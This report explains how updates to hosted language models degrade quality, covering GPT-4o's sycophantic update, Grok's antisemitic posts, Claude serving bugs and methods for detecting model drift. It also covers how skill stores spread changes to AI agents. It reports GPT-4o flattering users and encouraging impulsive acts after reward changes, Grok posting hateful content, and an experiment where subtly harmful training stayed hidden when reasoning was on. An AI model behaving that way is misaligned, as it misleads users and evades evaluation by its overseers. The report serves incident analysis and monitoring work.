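Engineers can use a kill switch or a rollback only if they can log in to the systems that operate it. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so an outage of those products can lock out the people trying to fix them. Before Code Orange, only a handful of staff had emergency access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare has since created backup ways to log in to 18 important services. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 staff took part in a drill across its engineering teams.

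Google had the same problem when a configuration change made its entire fleet crash repeatedly. Google reports that some engineers thought the office network had failed and went to secure rooms with backup access to the live systems. The engineer who made the change happened to see the complaints in the company's chat channels and reversed the change within five minutes. Google acknowledges that luck played a part. Its backup tools worked, but it concluded that staff needed more practice with them.

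The people responding also need a way to talk to each other. During the 2017 login failure, Google's teams expected to coordinate over the company's own chat and video services, but the fault had logged out 350 million users.

Emergency access carries a security risk. Google warns against special accounts that bypass the normal way of revoking credentials, because an attacker who took over one could keep using it. Widening emergency access, as Cloudflare did, gives attackers more accounts to target. A company can reduce that risk by making emergency permissions expire quickly and alerting other staff whenever someone uses them.

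## How have updates to hosted language models degraded service for many users at once?

A *hosted language model* runs on its provider's computers. People use it over the internet through an app such as ChatGPT or an *API*, which lets other companies' programs send it requests. Since 2025, several updates have made such models worse for many users at once while the servers kept running normally. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but OpenAI took about four days to begin rolling back a bad update to GPT-4o. Anthropic took a month to correct a fault that sent requests to the wrong servers.

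### What can change behind an unchanged name

Customers choose a model by name, but the provider can change any of the following without renaming it:

- **Weights:** the numbers that the model learned in training.
- **System prompt:** standing instructions that the provider adds to every conversation.
- **Default reasoning effort:** how long the model works through a problem before it answers.
- **Routing:** which servers handle a request, and sometimes which model.
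- **Numerical code:** the software that does the model's arithmetic on a particular type of chip and selects each word.
- **Surrounding application:** the program that decides, for example, how much of the earlier conversation the model receives.

Providers often update hosted language models without changing their names. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 10 February 2026, it changed GPT-5.2 Instant both in ChatGPT and for developers who used the API name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, 2026).

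Routing can also replace the model a customer selected. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user posted a log from 12 February showing that the older GPT-5.2 had answered a request meant for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's newer programming model. The user had checked the log only because the tool had become slower and felt different. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an explanation that safety checks for suspicious cybersecurity activity were rerouting some users. According to the same message, OpenAI planned to add notifications, so users were probably not getting any yet.

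### Why customers can rarely refuse a change

A hospital can postpone a Windows update because Windows runs on the hospital's own computers. Customers of a hosted model have no copy of their own, so they can't postpone changes in the same way. Some API customers can pin a dated version of the weights, but the provider still controls the servers, routing and numerical code that run it.

App users have less choice. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, and existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default on 5 May, paying users could keep its predecessor for three months. ChatGPT also switches people who reach their usage limits to smaller models, some of which are not in the model menu. On 16 March, OpenAI changed the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant to remove teasing phrases,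 and the notes mention no way to keep the earlier version.

### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to prompts, *reward signals* score them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals measure whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users.

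The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The new version also fuelled users' anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

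Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's skills and safety, had expert testers talk to it, and then tried the update on a small number of users. The skill test results were generally good and the trial users seemed to like the new version, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

That trial was a weak check on this fault because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings. A larger canary group would probably have given the same favourable result with greater statistical confidence.

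Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial results were good, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use for two days, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, but does not estimate how many used the faulty version. Spreading the release over a week might have spared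 many of them, if complaints from a smaller group had made the problem as clear.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model whose goals clearly differed from those the company wanted. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator instead suspected that the system prompt had caused the flattery. He said he had extracted the prompt before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the behavior. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on Sunday to fix the flattery, so the two versions would have differed even if the original prompt hadn't caused it.

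OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements look good. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference, but said it would announce even subtle changes in future.

### A habit that survived into later models

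In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also said it would let users choose among several default personalities. One of these, Nerdy, later caused a much milder regression. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its models started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors.

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" in November 2025, when it had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the increase did not look alarming. After the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, engineers found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. By those figures, mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

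A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style had given higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. The habit then spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, probably partly because OpenAI trains models on text written by earlier models. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training and picked up the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its programming agent, Codex, to suppress it.

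Goblins did little harm, but the case shows that rolling a language model back to earlier weights does not remove the bad version's answers from the data that will train the next version.

### Grok's outdated instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

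Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that an update to code Grok depended on unexpectedly brought back old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. xAI made the update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and it was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it published the new system prompt.

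That explains the timing, but other changes may have contributed. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model (post reproduced in Maginative, 2025). All three accounts could be correct. The old instructions may have had such a strong effect because training had already made the model prone to these answers, in which case deleting them left that tendency in place.

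xAI stopped Grok much sooner than OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update, probably because Grok's worst answers were public. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so outsiders could not see how common the flattery was unless users shared examples.

### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic eventually found three faults in the systems that ran the models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives the dates and causes of the faults.

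| Fault | Models affected | Began | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September; complete by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler fault in word selection | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 26 August | 4 to 12 September |

The routing fault sent some requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to *load balancing*, the way Anthropic shares requests among its servers, made the problem far worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.

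About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. This share is higher than 16% because each person sends many messages. Routing was also "sticky", so a person whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to return there. Without stickiness, someone who sent 100 requests while 0.8% were being misrouted would have had a 55% chance of at least one misrouted request. Stickiness tends to concentrate the same number of misrouted requests on fewer people, whose experience is then much worse than the average suggests.

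Customers who bought the same model through other companies were mostly unaffected. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected on Amazon's Bedrock service peaked at 0.18%, and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI were affected.

The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to words that should almost never be used, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and syntax errors appeared in code.

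The compiler fault was a latent defect that an earlier repair had hidden. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software discards the unlikely ones and picks from the rest. To save time, Anthropic's TPU servers found the likeliest tokens with an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. The fault developed as follows:

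1. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the *compiler*, which translates the software into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then disagree about which token was likeliest, and the best token sometimes vanished from the selection.
2. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for cases in which the best token disappeared.
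3. On 26 August 2025, engineers rewrote the selection code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong tokens for certain combinations of workload and model settings.

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a 97% probability as the next word after "The capital of France is". If the approximate method drops "Paris", the software has to pick from the words that share the remaining 3%. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the bug could appear or disappear when engineers turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

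### Why it took Anthropic weeks

Anthropic's tests did not show the decline users were reporting, because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and could still finish the test tasks. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it hard to find examples. The three faults had different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

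Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), first described two of the faults on 9 September, 35 days after the first one began. The company promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and said it would build tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

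Outside engineers disagreed about the lesson. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Mike Hearn criticises the company for relying on broad quality tests when it apparently lacked ordinary tests of the faulty code. A test that automatically compared the approximate method with an exact one might have caught the compiler bug, though a bug that depends on the surrounding operations can pass a test that runs one step alone. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind said that running one model on three kinds of chip is difficult, and asked whether that flexibility was worth the harm to customers. Each change to the serving software needs checking on all three.

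### Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, users again complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The API was unaffected, so customers who had built their own tools on it avoided all three.

| Change | Period in 2026 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Long waits made the program appear frozen |
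| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | The new Opus 4.7 model wrote too much |

Anthropic changed the reasoning effort deliberately. In its tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks, with slightly worse results. A message in Claude Code explained the change, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Others complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off.

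The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation for use in later steps. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the program was supposed to delete the older reasoning once. Instead, it deleted older reasoning at every later turn too, so Claude repeated itself and made odd choices. The deletions also prevented the program from reusing stored work, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits unusually quickly.

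This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. To catch it, a test would have had to leave a session idle for an hour, send at least two more messages and check how much reasoning went to the model with each. Anthropic later had two of its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

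The prompt limited the model to 25 words between actions and usually 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. When engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The limits had gone live on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a customer who noticed worse code could easily have blamed the new model.

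Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use exactly the same version as customers. It also promised to run broad tests for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to apply instructions written for one model only to that model. Any change that might make a model less capable will go through a period of observation and a gradual rollout.

### When engineers find no single cause

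OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex in autumn 2025, with a less clear result. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the company's main product measurements and its own use had shown no immediate evidence of a decline. A team nevertheless spent a week testing possible causes and found several small ones:

- Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it.
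- Codex summarises long conversations to make room for more text. Quality fell with each summary, and a growing share of sessions used them.
- A bug in word selection made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
- When the model failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted and recreated it, which was risky if something interrupted the work.

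Users had also connected more outside tools to Codex, which made their set-ups more complex, so part of the apparent decline may have come from more demanding use of the same system. OpenAI moved all its employees to the set-up that customers had, removed more than 60 feature flags to simplify the system, and created a permanent team to monitor how Codex performs in practice.

### How these failures differ from crashes

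Hosted models also have ordinary outages, which providers usually notice and repair quickly. On 12 February 2026 a routine deployment made some of ChatGPT's servers reject requests, and OpenAI (2026) reported that service fully recovered in 20 minutes. GitHub's *Some OpenAI models degraded in Copilot* (2026) reports that a fault at an outside model provider caused errors in GitHub's programming assistant.

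| Incident | Type | Time live | Reported extent |
|---|---|---:|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2026 | Outage | 20 minutes | Successful requests down about 35% at worst |
| GitHub Copilot, March 2026 | Outage | 18 minutes | Errors on about 30% of requests to one model |
| Grok, July 2025 | Worse behaviour | 16 hours | Not stated |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Worse behaviour | About 5 days | Full rollout in ChatGPT |
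| Claude Code reasoning bug, 2026 | Worse behaviour | 15 days | Sessions resumed after an idle hour |
| Claude routing fault, 2025 | Worse behaviour | 30 days | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |

A small fault that lasts for weeks can affect more requests than a short total outage. If traffic was steady, misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for the 24 days before 29 August affected as many requests as a total outage of about 4.6 hours. Customers would have reported a total outage within minutes. The misrouting did less harm than such an outage, though, because many misrouted requests may still have produced a usable answer.

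A degraded model is also harder to prove than a crash, because a user who gets a poor answer cannot easily tell whether the model has changed or the question was difficult. When customers complained about Claude Code in 2026, Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish their reports from normal variation. Fortune (2026) reported that users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic has repeatedly denied making its models worse on purpose.

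One user, Stella Laurenzo, gathered much stronger evidence than most by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 actions. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match closely. Her sessions may not have been typical, and few customers keep enough records to do a similar analysis.

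Unlike a crashed computer, a degraded model can keep producing faulty work until somebody fixes it, and rolling back the update does not correct that work. Fixing Claude Code in April 2026 did not correct any faulty programs it had written in March. OpenAI cannot withdraw advice that people followed while GPT-4o was encouraging impulsive decisions. Anthropic reset subscribers' usage limits in April 2026, which compensated them for lost use but did not identify which of their files needed checking.

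### Why providers keep changing their models

Providers often change models because customers ask for improvements. The change to Claude Code's reasoning effort followed complaints about long waits, and OpenAI's update to GPT-5.3 Instant removed phrases such as "You'll never believe". Other changes are meant to improve efficiency. The faulty change to idle sessions, for example, was supposed to reduce what customers paid to resume their work.

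Fast central updates also help providers fix problems. OpenAI could reduce GPT-4o's flattery overnight because it could change the system prompt for everyone at once. Rerouting suspected hackers to a less capable model would work poorly if they could refuse the change.

These are better arguments for making changes quickly than for making them without notice. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the difference to be subtle, which proved wrong. Notice would have taken little effort and would have given users a possible explanation for the new behaviour. But its value is limited, because a provider can announce only the changes it knows about. Anthropic could have told customers about the load-balancing change of 29 August, but would probably have described it as routine.

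## How can a drop in a hosted model's quality be detected?

Customers who suspect that a hosted model has got worse can give the old and new versions the same tasks and count the successes. If the old version is no longer available, they can compare the new version's answers with ones they saved from the old version. Most customers have neither the old version nor saved answers, so they rely on memory and a few bad answers.

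### Why complaints are weak evidence

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Suppose a model completes 80% of tasks and 100,000 people each give it three. About 800 of them will see it fail all three times (0.2³ = 0.8%) even if the model hasn't changed, and they are probably the most likely to complain.

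A single failed test is just as hard to interpret. In a small manual trial of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function generated by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests a silent infrastructure change, but ordinary variation in the model's output would explain one failure equally well.

Users also change, since they may try harder tasks as they come to trust a model, and they learn where it goes wrong. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the more likely explanation for that year's complaints about GPT-4 was that people saw more of its flaws once the novelty had worn off.

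Complaints can still be right, as they were about Claude in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic says it was able to find the Claude Code faults because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. A complaint is a good reason to run a test, especially if it includes a prompt that other people can repeat.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the old and new versions' success rates. If each version attempts its own random set of tasks, the number each needs is:

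**n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the *power*) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good (the *significance level*). The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For a fall from 80% to 78%:

7.84 × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.78 × 0.22] / 0.02² ≈ 6,500

| Success rate falls from 80% to | Trials needed per version |
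|---:|---:|
| 70% | about 290 |
| 75% | about 1,090 |
| 78% | about 6,500 |
| 79% | about 25,600 |

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces these numbers, because a task that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. Only tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails affect the difference between their scores. If *d* is the share of such tasks, the general formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives becomes:

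**n ≈ 7.84 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

If the versions' results were unrelated, *d* would be about 33% and the test would again need 6,500 tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb, based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, that makes *d* about 16% here, so 3,100 tasks would be enough. Two versions of one model may disagree less often than that, and if they disagree on only 5% of tasks, about 970 tasks will be enough.

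Running each task several times also helps, because it averages out the randomness in the answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest statistically significant gap from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. But repetition cannot make up for an unrepresentative set of tasks. Ten questions about one passage also don't count as ten independent tasks. Miller found that treating such questions as independent on one reading test made the margin of error look about a third of its true size.

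A comparison that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. If both versions score 80% on separate sets of 1,000 tasks, the new version could still be about 3.5 points worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore states how large a change each test could have missed. It also first compares a model with itself to measure how much two runs differ when nothing has changed.

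### Lost ability or changed style?

The choice of tasks can make a study of drift misleading. An early study, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's scores fell sharply on recognising prime numbers and writing code, and many readers concluded that it had become less capable.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) found that all 500 numbers in the original maths test were prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so the test favoured the March version. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, both versions turned out to be guessing and did about equally badly. In the coding test, the June version had added ordinary text around its programs. The original study had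 checked only whether the whole answer would run as it stood, not whether the code was correct.

The critics were right that this was no evidence of lost ability. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. But a change in how a model behaves can do as much damage as a loss of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that one added sentence can break a company's software if it runs the model's answer directly. A good test suite scores correctness and format separately, and includes questions that don't all have the same right answer.

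### Test suites that run every day

Customers can run a fixed suite of tasks each day and plot the results, but small suites miss small declines. By Wang's rule, comparing two days' results on the same 50 tasks would reliably detect only a drop of about 16 points or more from 80%. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would also raise about 18 false alarms a year, unless the customer uses a sequential test.

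Larger test suites cost more to run. DailyBench, a public project, tested five models four times a day in 2025 and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). A company that depends on a model can easily afford that, though it is expensive for a volunteer.

Many test suites use a second language model as a judge, and a hosted judge can change too. *MOSS* (2026) lists this as a long-term risk, and the monitoring system it describes, which covers search and recommendations, records the judge's identity with every run. A customer can also keep a set of old answers and have the judge rescore them on each run, since a change in those scores means the judge has changed.

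### Is it still the same model?

Another approach is to ask whether an interface still serves the same model, without deciding which answers are good. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this in three steps:

1. Collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a trusted copy of the model, and the same from the interface.
2. Compare the answers token by token, and measure whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source.
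3. Repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two groups to see how large a gap chance alone would produce.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, spending less than $1 on each test. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those produced by Meta's published weights.

The test is weaker against subtle changes. Providers often *quantize* a model, rounding its weights to make it cheaper to run. Gao and colleagues detected a typical alteration 77% of the time, but did much worse with the mildest rounding. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports detection rates below 20% for quantized versions of smaller models. It also reports large differences between copies of one model running on different software, so a customer could accuse an honest provider.

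In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine which tools a model chooses. They offer it several that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and record its choice 50 times in each of 20 situations. Their test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When they added a provider's system prompt to an unchanged model, the test raised an alarm in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' test. Those alarms are false for a customer who only wants to know whether a reseller has substituted a cheaper model, but useful to one whose product depends on the model's wording.

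### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens with each answer. Small changes to a model show up in these probabilities long before they affect the chosen words. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" every hour, request one token in reply and compare the average log probabilities from one 24-hour period with those from the next. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. They estimate that it would cost 14 cents a year per model, against $146 for Gao and colleagues' method at the same hourly rate.

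Researchers watched 189 services from ten providers for over four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two did not reply. Two others declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a hosted model without seeing its token probabilities. Only 23% of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. The method searches for prompts to which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With the randomness setting at its minimum, both tokens still appear from time to time, but a tiny change to the model breaks the tie and one of them disappears. Daily checks on 53 services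 over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different one twice its size.

These methods are cheap enough to run constantly, but they detect a change without showing whether quality rose or fell, so an alarm should lead to a fuller test on the customer's own tasks. They also miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 24 independent hourly probes would have had only an 18% chance of hitting a wrong server at least once. The methods would also have missed the Claude Code decline of 2026, because the API had not changed.

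### What pinning fixes

Developers can avoid some changes by *pinning*, which means requesting an exact version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", instead of a general name that the provider can point at newer versions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found a large change in behaviour under one general name. In long test conversations in August, ChatGPT-5's API version showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. The same dated model graded both sets, so a change in the grader is unlikely to explain the difference.

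Pinning seems to keep the weights stable. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tracked the dated GPT-4o version above from June to December 2025 and detected no change in it or in the other 18 OpenAI services they watched. They deliberately set a high alarm threshold, so they could have missed small shifts.

But pinning a model version keeps only the weights unchanged. The provider can still change the routing and numerical code, as well as the system prompt and default settings in its own apps. A developer who needs the prompt and settings to stay the same has to build on the API and store both with the version name.

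Pinning also ends when the provider retires the version. In 2023 OpenAI kept old API versions for only a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted. A customer who has avoided a series of small changes then receives them all at once, on a date the provider chooses. If the prompts need rewriting for the new model, *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends testing the new model and the new prompts separately before combining them. Customers should also find out whether requests to the old version will return an error or be redirected to another model after retirement. An error is inconvenient but obvious, whereas a redirect like Together AI's keeps the product running on a model the customer hasn't tested.

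### When users are happier and the model is worse

Average satisfaction can rise while a model's behaviour deteriorates, partly because an average can hide a badly affected minority. Suppose 80% of users approve of a model's answers. After an update, approval rises to 82% in ordinary conversations but falls to 50% in the 5% of conversations that concern a personal crisis. Overall approval rises to 80.4%.

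Sycophancy is harder to detect because even the users it harms may approve of it. A user told that a reckless plan is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up and regret the plan months later. This is why the results of OpenAI's trial of its flattering GPT-4o update looked favourable.

The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised afterwards should include long conversations. *FIGS* (2026), which tests for sycophancy over five user messages, found that 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, often once the user had begun to push back. It also penalises cold or lecturing answers, which appear earlier in the conversation, so a developer cannot pass just by making the model less friendly.

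Kaplan's experiments suggest testing each behaviour separately, with the model's step-by-step reasoning both on and off. He trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model behaved steadily worse as that share rose. But with reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful.

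Kaplan deliberately damaged two small models, so larger hosted models may behave differently. If they behave the same way, though, a bad update could introduce a latent defect that passes every test at the normal reasoning setting and appears when someone later shortens the reasoning to save time or money.

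## How do shared skill stores spread changes to many AI agents?

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, using tools to read files, run code or send messages. A *skill* is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A *skill store* is a shared collection of skills or learned lessons that many agents load. Editing one skill in the store can change how a fleet of agents behaves, even if the model stays the same.

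### What a skill contains

Every skill has a text file called SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a description, followed by the instructions. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* explains that an agent loads a skill in three stages:

1. At startup, it loads the name and description of every installed skill, at about 100 tokens each.
2. When a request matches a description, it reads that skill's instructions, which normally take up less than 5,000 tokens.
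3. It opens the skill's other files only when it needs them. If it runs a script, it sees the output but not the code.

A mistake in a skill's description can affect any session, because every agent with the skill installed reads it. If the description is too broad, agents may use the skill for unsuitable tasks. A mistake in the instructions has no effect until an agent gets a matching task, which could take months for a skill that prepares annual accounts. A faulty script may be the hardest to notice, because the agent can run it without reading it.

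The open specification for skills, reproduced in Public Agent Wiki's *Agent Skills specification (SKILL.md format, verbatim)*, has no separate version field, so version control depends mostly on the system that distributes the skill.

### How people and agents share skills

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted 2,014,000 skills in public collections, up from about 37,000 in January 2026. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the number of different skills is probably lower.

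Claude Code users can also install *plugins*, which bundle skills with other extensions, from catalogues called marketplaces. Anthropic turns on automatic updates by default for most of its official marketplaces and for those added from a claude.ai account. For other marketplaces, including community and third-party ones, they are off by default.

Employers can distribute skills faster through Anthropic's business plans, where an organisation's owner can upload a skill that Anthropic immediately provides to every member. The skill also loads in Claude Code when members sign in with their Claude accounts. Members can turn it off. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* page still says that claude.ai has no central distribution of custom skills, but that page is probably out of date, because Anthropic's help page gives step-by-step instructions for the upload.

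| Source of the skill | How a change arrives | Ways to limit or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation's owner, on claude.ai | Immediately, for every member | Members can turn it off; a plugin can limit it to one group |
| Most official Claude Code marketplaces | Automatically | Users can turn off automatic updates |
| Other Claude Code marketplaces | On request, unless the user turns on automatic updates | Version numbers; separate "stable" and "latest" catalogues |
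| Claude API | Shared with the developer's whole workspace | Developers can pin a version |
| OpenClaw plugins | The user runs an update command | Users can pin a version |

OpenClaw, another agent program, advises users to prefer pinned versions and to treat installing a plugin like running code. In Onyx, a workplace AI product, an administrator can make a skill mandatory, and deleting a skill removes it for everyone with access.

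The stable and latest catalogues come closest to a staged rollout. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains how an administrator can use them to give different groups different versions of a plugin. But no automatic check holds back a faulty update, so somebody has to watch the early group and decide when to give the others the update. Administrators can also build a read-only set of plugins into their machines' system image, which turns off automatic updates for those plugins.

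Pinning a skill does not freeze everything it uses. If the instructions tell the agent to fetch a web page, the page's owner can change what the agent reads without changing the skill.

Agents can also write skills themselves. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) describes SkillCraft, a set of 126 tasks in which agents save successful sequences of tool calls for later use. If a fleet shares a library of these saved skills, any agent that can write to it can change how the others work.

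### From an edit to its effect

Suppose a company has a skill for refunding duplicate payments. It tells agents to look for two payments of the same amount by the same customer on the same day. An author removes the words "on the same day" to catch duplicates that arrive late. Customers who pay the same subscription fee every month now appear to have paid twice. If the company distributes the skill as a Claude Code plugin, the change takes effect as follows:

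1. The author saves the new instructions in the marketplace's repository. A reviewer could compare the two texts, or run both versions on old payments.
2. The author runs Anthropic's validation command. On a marketplace it checks the catalogue but does not open the skill files. On a plugin it also checks whether each skill's header is readable. Neither check would find the bad refund rule.
3. If the plugin has a version number, users receive the change only after the author raises the number. Without one, every saved change to the repository counts as a new version. Requiring a new number would give the company a point at which to approve the release.
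4. When a user starts a session, Claude Code downloads the new version if automatic updates are on. An administrator could give it to one group first.
5. The current session keeps using the old version unless the user reloads the plugins. The next session loads the new one, and could record which version it has.
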